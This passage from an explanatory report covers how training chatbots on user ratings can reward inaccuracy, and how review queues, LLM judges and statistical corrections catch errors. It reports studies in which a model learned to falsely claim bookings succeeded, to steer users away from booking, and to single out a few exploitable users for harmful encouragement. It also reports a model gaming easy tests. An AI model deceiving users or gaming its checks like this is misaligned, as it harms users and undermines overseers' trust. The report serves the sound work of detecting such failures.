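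Han and colleagues report no measure of factual accuracy for the three versions. They noticed that the Love reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone. The extra hearts are therefore not evidence that the answers became more or less accurate. The researchers could spot the goodbyes by reading transcripts, but a habit of making plausible mistakes would have been much harder to see.

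### Learning which users to mislead

Even someone reading transcripts may miss a model's habit if it appears only with certain users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how a model could learn such a habit. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, whose replies and ratings came from other language models.

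In the test most relevant to accuracy, a user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The user tends to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot admits the failure and a thumbs-up if it says it has made the booking. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to claim success. It also learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

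In another test, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drug use. Here the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when just 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from background information about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The background often described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed such obvious clues.

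This would be hard to see in an average. If a model misleads 2 percent of users and treats the rest well, a random sample of 100 conversations will contain about two bad ones, and users will have given both a thumbs-up. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour, with mixed results. They added ordinary safety training data, which made up 75 percent of the data in some runs. The therapy chatbot then did better on the standard tests, but its harmful behaviour hardly changed. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking chatbot from lying about its success, but it still steered users away from booking, which GPT-4o-mini was worse at recognising.

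All the users were artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the scenarios are unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model trained this way can find a small group of exploitable users, but not that any product has done so. The researchers found similar harmful behaviour after training the larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters. Paid raters are harder to target individually, because the model normally has no information about who will rate its answer. It can still learn to exploit weaknesses that most raters share, such as not having time to look things up.

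### Mixing ratings with other signals

Developers rarely train on a single rating. The most obvious defence is to combine the rating with a more direct measure of accuracy, but this works only if they choose the weights well. Suppose that a fact-check also scores each answer, and that this score equals the answer's truth plus random error that has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to persuasiveness. The table shows what to expect from an answer one standard deviation above average on each possible score, with truth and persuasiveness as in the earlier example.

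| Score used for selection | Expected truth | Expected persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Rating alone | 0.45 | 1.79 |
| Fact-check alone | 0.71 | 0 |
| Fact-check plus rating | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Fact-check plus a quarter of the rating | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The rating contains some information about truth, so giving it a small weight improves the combined score. At full weight, it makes the combined score worse than the fact-check alone. This may be similar to the problem OpenAI described, in which an often useful signal weakened the influence of a better one. Meta's weights had the same problem on a smaller scale. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a response already scores well for helpfulness. A chatbot could then still say goodbye to someone who was leaving, but it would gain nothing by saying it to someone who wasn't.

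### Limiting how hard to optimise

Another defence is to limit how far training moves the model from its original behaviour, often with a penalty that grows as its choice of words becomes less like the original's. Han and colleagues used such a penalty and chose the best of only four candidate responses at a time, but the goodbyes still increased. Meta's team for AI characters now treats an unusually high predicted win rate as a warning, after version 12 scored higher without improving engagement.

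In the simple formula, limiting how far training raises ratings reduces the gains in truth and persuasiveness by the same proportion. Choosing the best of four answers yields an expected truth of 0.46 and an expected persuasiveness of 1.84, while choosing the best of 100 yields 1.12 and 4.49. A limit therefore doesn't make ratings a better measure of accuracy. It helps mainly when the relationship between ratings and quality gets worse at the extremes, as it did when Meta's chatbot began repeating its goodbyes.

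### Asking later

Delayed ratings reflect what people discover after acting on an answer. A user who reaches the airport without a ticket, for example, will rate the booking chatbot differently than they did right after the chat. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating that hindsight during training instead of waiting for it. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction follows similar reasoning.

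The method works only for errors that someone discovers. A person who repeats the wrong date for the end of George W. Bush's presidency may never find out, and most of the Claude users who had acted on a false belief still held it. Waiting also makes it harder to tell which answer caused the result. Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from a response than hearts are. Williams and colleagues expect that if developers learn to train effectively on distant outcomes, any manipulation a model learns will become more effective, because the model could influence users over many conversations.

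### Checks that the model has not trained on

The remaining defence is to measure accuracy separately and give the checker the information needed to judge the answer. False positives rose much less when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, and accuracy rose when Chandna and colleagues supplied the missing passages. But rewarding only accuracy lowers judged helpfulness. When correctness was the only reward, the model's explanations for its answers to the passage questions were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "not sure". A developer who wants answers that people can follow still needs people's ratings.

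A check on accuracy can also become less reliable when a model is trained to pass it. Passing two easy tests was a reasonable sign that a program worked until Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for doing so. They could tell that the model had not become better at programming only because they had not used the rest of the tests, around 32 per problem, in its training. A developer who trains on fact-checks similarly needs to set aside questions, sources or checkers that never contribute to the reward and that the developer does not use repeatedly to choose between versions of the model.

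## Using automated measures to choose what people review

Checking every answer against good evidence would cost too much, so developers need a way to choose which answers people review. In a review queue, software scores every answer for how likely it is to be wrong. Answers that score above a threshold go to a person, and the rest go through unchecked. The reviewers' verdicts also help correct the scores. If 30 percent of the answers with a score of 0.8 turn out to be wrong, the developer can read 0.8 as a 30 percent chance of error.

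### A queue of 1,350 answers

In this invented example, a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, and 5 percent of them are wrong. The software flags 80 percent of the wrong answers and 10 percent of the good ones.

| | Wrong | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

People review the 1,350 flagged answers, of which 400, or 30 percent, are wrong. A random sample of the same size would have contained about 68 errors, so reviewers see about six times as many errors by checking flagged answers. But nobody reviews the other 100 errors, and reviewers overlook some of the 400. If they catch 70 percent, they find 280 and miss 120, so 220 of the 500 errors remain.

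The developer can change these numbers by moving the threshold.

| Threshold | Wrong answers flagged | Good answers flagged | Answers to review | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 2% | 440 | 325 |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 1,350 | 220 |
| Loose | 96% | 40% | 4,280 | 164 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one adds 2,930 reviews and removes 56 more errors. If the developer kept the middle threshold and gave reviewers enough time and evidence to catch 90 percent of the errors they see, it would remove 80 more errors rather than 56. Careful reviewing is therefore the better choice here, even if each review takes three times as long.

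### What can raise a flag

A model that is guessing often gives a different answer when asked again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measured this inconsistency in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sampled ten answers to the same question and grouped two answers together if each implied the other. They then calculated the entropy of the groups, much as Hou and colleagues did for citations. If all ten answers say that George W. Bush left office in 2009, even in different words, the entropy is 0. If six say 2009 and four say 2008, it is 0.97.

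Farquhar and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while three alternatives, including the entropy of the exact wording, averaged about 0.69 or 0.70. The flag in the invented queue has an AUROC of 0.85, so a queue that relied on semantic entropy alone would probably do worse.

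Semantic entropy can raise false alarms over differences that don't matter. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The software put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. More seriously, semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently. If a chatbot has wrongly learned that Bush left office in 2008 and says so every time, the entropy is 0. Training can produce such errors too. The model in Chandna and colleagues' rerun nearly always picked the same letter, so asking it again would hardly ever have exposed a mistake.

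A check against sources, such as SAFE, can catch a mistake that a model makes consistently because the evidence comes from outside the model. It misses errors that the source also contains, and it may miss dangerous omissions. For example, an answer could pass a check of every claim if it gives the correct adult dose of a medicine but doesn't mention that children need less.

A developer can also ask an LLM judge whether each answer is good and flag the ones it is unsure about for human review. How well this works depends heavily on how the developer measures the judge's confidence. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested four judge models on pairs of answers with known human preferences. The judges' stated confidence scores had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.50, no better than guessing at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones. The probability that a judge assigned to its verdict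 did better, at 0.66 to 0.80. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities raised this slightly, to between 0.69 and 0.82. A judge can still be confidently wrong, especially if it has learned the same false fact as the chatbot.

Several models could judge each answer, with a person reviewing any split decision. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), three judges agreed on the accuracy of answers 89.4 percent of the time, averaged over pairs of judges. If each judge gave only two possible verdicts, the three were split on about 16 percent of answers, few enough for people to review. But judges that lack the same knowledge can all accept the same false claim, so the paper is wrong to treat high agreement as confirmation that the judging is reliable. Two of its judges were versions of Llama 4, and the third, GPT-4o-mini, was judging its own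 answers.

Choosing answers for review by users' thumbs-downs needs no extra computation. In the earlier thumbs example, answers with a thumbs-down were wrong slightly more often than the answers in this queue, but they included only 48 of the chatbot's 10,000 errors.

These signals miss different errors, so a developer can catch more by flagging an answer when any one of them suggests a problem. This also produces more false alarms, all of which reviewers have to read.

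### A promised rate of agreement with people

Confidence scores don't tell a developer where to put the threshold. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to set it so that an LLM judge's accepted verdicts agree with people at a promised rate. It works on choices between two answers:

1. Collect human preferences on a few hundred pairs of answers. The main experiments used 500.
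2. Have the judge choose a winner in each pair and measure its confidence. The researchers did this by prompting the judge up to five times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and averaging its probabilities.
3. Start with a very strict threshold. Count the verdicts it accepts and how many of them disagree with people, then calculate how high the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be, given the size of the sample.
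4. Lower the threshold step by step until that upper limit exceeds the rate of disagreement that the developer will allow, and keep the last threshold that passed.

Suppose the developer wants at least 90 percent agreement and will accept a 10 percent risk that the chosen threshold falls short. At one threshold, the judge accepts 200 pairs and disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6 percent. The upper limit on the disagreement rate is 8.8 percent, so the threshold passes. At a looser threshold, the judge accepts 300 pairs and disagrees on 25, or 8.3 percent. That rate is below 10 percent, but its upper limit is 10.8 percent, so the developer keeps the stricter threshold.

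That allowance for luck makes a large difference. On Chatbot Arena votes, the method met a target of 85 percent agreement in 91 percent of 1,000 random splits of the data. An alternative that used GPT-4 as the judge and set the threshold by the observed rate alone met it in 54 percent.

The "escalate" in the title means that a cheap model judges each pair first and passes it to a stronger, more expensive one only when its confidence is low. In the same test, the judges were confident enough to decide 63 percent of the pairs, and GPT-4 decided only 17.5 percent of those. In a working queue, the remaining 37 percent would go to people.

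People also find those pairs harder. When Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels per pair, an average of 90 percent of raters sided with the majority on pairs the judges accepted, but only 82 percent did on pairs they declined. This suggests that the judges' low confidence reflects real difficulty in the pairs. It also means that reviewers get the cases where one person's opinion is least reliable, so those cases may need more than one reviewer.

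The method guarantees agreement with the human majority, not accuracy. If most people prefer the long answer about Bush with the wrong date, a judge that also picks it satisfies the guarantee. Suppose people choose the more accurate answer 70 percent of the time, and the judge agrees with them 90 percent of the time. The judge could then be right as little as 60 percent of the time, if its disagreements all fall on pairs that people judged correctly, or as much as 80 percent, if they all fall on pairs that people got wrong.

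The guaranteed rate of agreement is also an average, so a judge could reach 90 percent overall while agreeing with people on 98 percent of cooking questions and 70 percent of medical ones. The guarantee assumes that future pairs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. It still held when Jung and colleagues set the threshold on answers from some models and tested it on answers from others. Training a model to score well with the judge would be a harder test, because the training would reinforce answers the judge overrates.

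### Guarantees about correctness

Several methods from 2026 extend this work. SCOPE guarantees a limit on the average rate of disagreement and uses the judge's averaged probabilities. With a limit of 10 percent, its four judges accepted 43 to 58 percent of the Chatbot Arena pairs. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends such guarantees from pairs to larger sets of answers. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) also uses human preferences to set its thresholds. SCOPE, this last method and *Trust or Escalate* all count a verdict as correct when it matches what people preferred.

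In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) instead aim to limit how often a judge is wrong about whether an answer is true. The judge first assesses the answer without searching the web. If its confidence is too low, it searches and judges again using the top three results. If its confidence is still too low, it abstains. The researchers set both confidence thresholds using questions that have stored answers.

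The table shows the share of verdicts that one judge, Qwen3-14B, could keep when judging answers from Llama-3.1-70B on four sets of factual questions.

| Allowed share of wrong verdicts | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 46% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| 20% | 100% | 51% | 77% | 53% |

Search raised the share of verdicts that a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, could keep from 7 percent to 82 percent when it judged its own answers to Natural Questions and 20 percent of verdicts were allowed to be wrong. But a developer who wants 95 percent of verdicts to be right would have to send almost all the harder questions to people.

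A judge with a low rate of wrong verdicts can still miss every error. In the invented queue, where only 5 percent of the answers are wrong, a judge that called every answer correct would be wrong 5 percent of the time, which is within a 10 percent limit. A developer who wants to find errors also needs to know what share of the wrong answers the judge rejects.

The experiment has no human reviewers. In its main results, a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether each answer matched the stored one. Comparing two short answers is much easier than judging one without a stored answer, but the thresholds limit only disagreement with that model's labels, including any it got wrong.

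### The errors outside the queue

Reviewers who see only flagged answers learn nothing about the other 8,650. If the developer uses their verdicts to improve the score, it may get better at separating good answers from bad ones within the queue, but the verdicts won't help it detect a kind of error that it never flags. The queue also gives a poor estimate of how often the chatbot is wrong, because the true rate is somewhere between the 2.8 percent of answers in which reviewers find errors and the 13.5 percent that the software flags.

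People therefore also need to review a random sample of all answers, flagged or not. Suppose they check another 1,000 answers from the same chatbot, with enough time and evidence to label each one correctly. On average, the sample will look like this.

| | Answers | Flag minus error |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and wrong | 40 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Flagged but good | 95 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Not flagged but wrong | 10 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
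| Not flagged and good | 855 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The flag overcounts errors by 95 − 10 = 85 per 1,000 answers, or 8.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from the 13.5 percent flagged among the original 10,000 answers gives the correct error rate of 5 percent.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to LLM judges and proves that the estimate is right on average for any sample size. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

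The random sample alone would also have given 5 percent, since 50 of its 1,000 answers are wrong. The flags are meant to reduce the margin of error, but in this example the simple subtraction increases it. The 95 percent margin is about 1.4 points for the sample alone and about 2.1 points for the corrected estimate. The flag misclassifies about 10.5 percent of answers, about twice the share the chatbot gets wrong, so using it adds more noise than it removes.

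A refinement called PPI++ fixes this by giving the flags a weight between 0 and 1:

estimate = error rate in sample + weight × (flagged share of all answers − flagged share of sample)

If 15 percent of the sample is flagged, compared with 13.5 percent of all answers, the sample probably overrepresents errors too, so the formula lowers the estimate. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the flags. The best weight here is about 0.26, which reduces the margin to 1.2 points. Getting the same precision from a random sample alone would take about 220 more labels.

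*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that prediction-powered inference sometimes does worse than ordinary statistics when there are very few labels, and sets a minimum of 15. Fifteen labels are far too few when errors are rare. If 5 percent of answers are wrong, a random sample of 15 has a 46 percent chance of containing no errors.

The correction removes the flag's mistakes from the estimate, but not the reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers catch only 70 percent of the errors in the random sample, they find 35 instead of 50. The average excess then appears to be 10 points, and the estimate is 13.5 − 10 = 3.5 percent. Reviewing more answers would not correct this bias.

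### Helping reviewers find errors

Some researchers have tried to help reviewers catch more faults by having a second model point out possible ones. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes one such model, CriticGPT, built at OpenAI. It takes a question and an answer, usually code, then quotes each passage it flags as faulty and comments on it.

To train CriticGPT, researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Contractors who knew what the bug was then compared critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings for RLHF. The inserted bugs made it easier to tell a critique that had found a real problem from one that only sounded thorough.

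CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced, raters preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones 63 percent of the time. That result is weaker evidence, partly because it measures preference and partly because a person had already caught every bug in this group.

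CriticGPT also reported nonexistent faults and flagged trivial ones much more often than people did. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also more nonexistent ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted or edited them wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques contained fewer nonexistent faults than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working alone.

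McAleese and colleagues tested whether the critic could find errors that reviewers had missed by running it on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24 percent of cases said that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6 percent of the time.

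The comparison combines two effects, because the critiques were used both to select answers for re-examination and to show the contractor what to look for. Nobody checked the new verdicts independently, so it may also include cases where the contractor accepted an invented fault. Even so, it suggests that critiques can help select which answers people review, as well as help people review them. Giving priority to tasks whose critiques scored highly also turned up more real problems and fewer invented ones.

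A developer should count both effects. Suppose a critic helps the reviewers in the example catch 85 percent of the 400 errors instead of 70 percent, or 60 more. If its invented faults also lead them to reject a tenth of the 950 good answers in the queue, they throw out 95. That tradeoff may be acceptable for legal advice, where an error has serious consequences, but not for recipe suggestions.

### Corrections that a judge overlooks

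Users also point out faults, and a developer might have a model revise the criticised answer and let an LLM judge decide whether the revision is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that users' written complaints help models fix answers, but they also found that LLM judges are unreliable at comparing the revision with the original.

For a test with known errors, they took answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about code, mathematics and logic, and had a model make four altered versions of each. One version reversed cause and effect, one left out a crucial detail, one replaced a name with a wrong one, and one reversed a logical condition. The model also wrote a complaint about each error. A strong model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, then revised the answers with and without the complaint. The strong model fixed 95.6 percent of the errors with the complaint and 86.3 percent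 without it. The small model fixed 77.9 percent with it and 42.7 percent without it.

The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions of each answer and could choose either or declare a tie. For the strong model, it preferred the revision made without the complaint 37.8 percent of the time and the one made with it 27.2 percent. These preferences may have been right, because both revisions had often fixed the error and the one made without the complaint might have been better in other ways. The researchers therefore looked only at cases where the revision made with the complaint had fixed the error and the other had not.

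| Model that made the revisions | Source of the fault | Cases | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Inserted | 205 | 54.6% |
| Small | Inserted | 574 | 80.9% |
| Strong | Real conversation | 215 | 34% |
| Small | Real conversation | 274 | 54% |

In the first row, the judge chose the answer that still contained the error, or called a tie, 45.4 percent of the time. It could recognise these kinds of errors in principle, since it preferred the original answers at least 96 percent of the time when comparing them with the altered ones, which were otherwise nearly identical. The revisions differed in many other ways, and those made without a complaint tended to contain more changes of tone and formatting and fewer of substance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the stylistic changes distracted the judge from the error.

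They also found that models have more trouble judging fixes for errors they can't fix without help. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it picked the fixed answer 87.7 percent of the time for errors it had been able to fix without help, but only 72.2 percent of the time for errors it had needed the user's complaint to fix. A model judge is therefore least reliable on the errors where a user's comment helps most.

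The results from real conversations are less certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro also decided which revisions had fixed the fault, although it could read the complaint for that task. The kappa between its decisions and a human check was only 0.24 for real conversations, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors, so some of the judge's apparent failures on real conversations may come from wrong labels. The researchers had hoped that people could compare the revisions directly, but the answers were too long and specialised.

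Even a simple statement that an answer was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, raised the strong model's success rate by 3.4 percentage points and the small model's by 10.3. It is therefore useful to keep the complaint with the answer in a review queue. A judge or reviewer who reads the complaint has a specific fault to look for. Without it, they may choose between two polished revisions based on style.

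### Testing a measure on the ratings it should check

Developers often test a flag against ordinary human ratings, which assumes the ratings are right. If the flag is meant to find errors that raters miss, this test can make the better of two flags look worse.

Suppose raters label all 10,000 answers in the example and notice 350 of the 500 errors. The other 150 are too well written for them to spot. Flag A catches the 350 obvious errors and none of the others. Flag B catches 280 of the obvious errors and 120 of the well-written ones, for a total of 400.

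| | Errors caught, by the raters' labels | Errors actually caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flag A | 350 of 350 (100%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Flag B | 280 of 350 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |

A scores better than B against the raters' labels, and B's 120 most valuable discoveries count as false alarms. If the developer then adjusts B to match the labels, B will learn not to flag the errors that people most need help with.

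High agreement between a judge and people is ambiguous for the same reason. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 LLM judges and found that some agreed with the human consensus more than people usually agree with each other. According to the paper, these judges might be more reliable than a typical person, or they might be oversimplifying difficult cases. Collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right.

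Published accounts of automated measures in use tend to describe small checks like this and don't report how many errors the whole system missed. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) covers tools that answer business support questions from retrieved documents. Two experts reviewed 60 answers, and the LLM judge matched their majority verdict on invented information 88 percent of the time. With so few cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78 to 94 percent. The experts also saw the same case details and documents as the judge, so they could all have accepted the same false answer if a document was out of date.

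*HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of people and AI agents working together, has two people label each sampled item independently and a third settle disagreements. This reduces careless mistakes, but the reviewers use the same rubric as the LLM judge, so they can all miss a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. In medicine, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate but doesn't report a hospital using it.

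To avoid this circularity, a developer needs labels that don't come from the raters' ordinary impressions. For code, these can come from running hidden tests. For factual claims, a specialist can consult sources that neither the judge nor the original raters saw. The reviewer shouldn't know whether an answer was flagged, since people who expect a fault are more likely to report one. The developer can ensure this without extra work by mixing the random sample into the queue unmarked.

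Developers can also insert known errors into good answers, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT, and count how many the flag and the reviewers each catch. This would reveal the reviewers' 70 percent catch rate, which can't be calculated from their verdicts alone. McAleese and colleagues caution that inserted bugs are quite different from the ones models naturally make, so the catch rate for real errors could be higher or lower.
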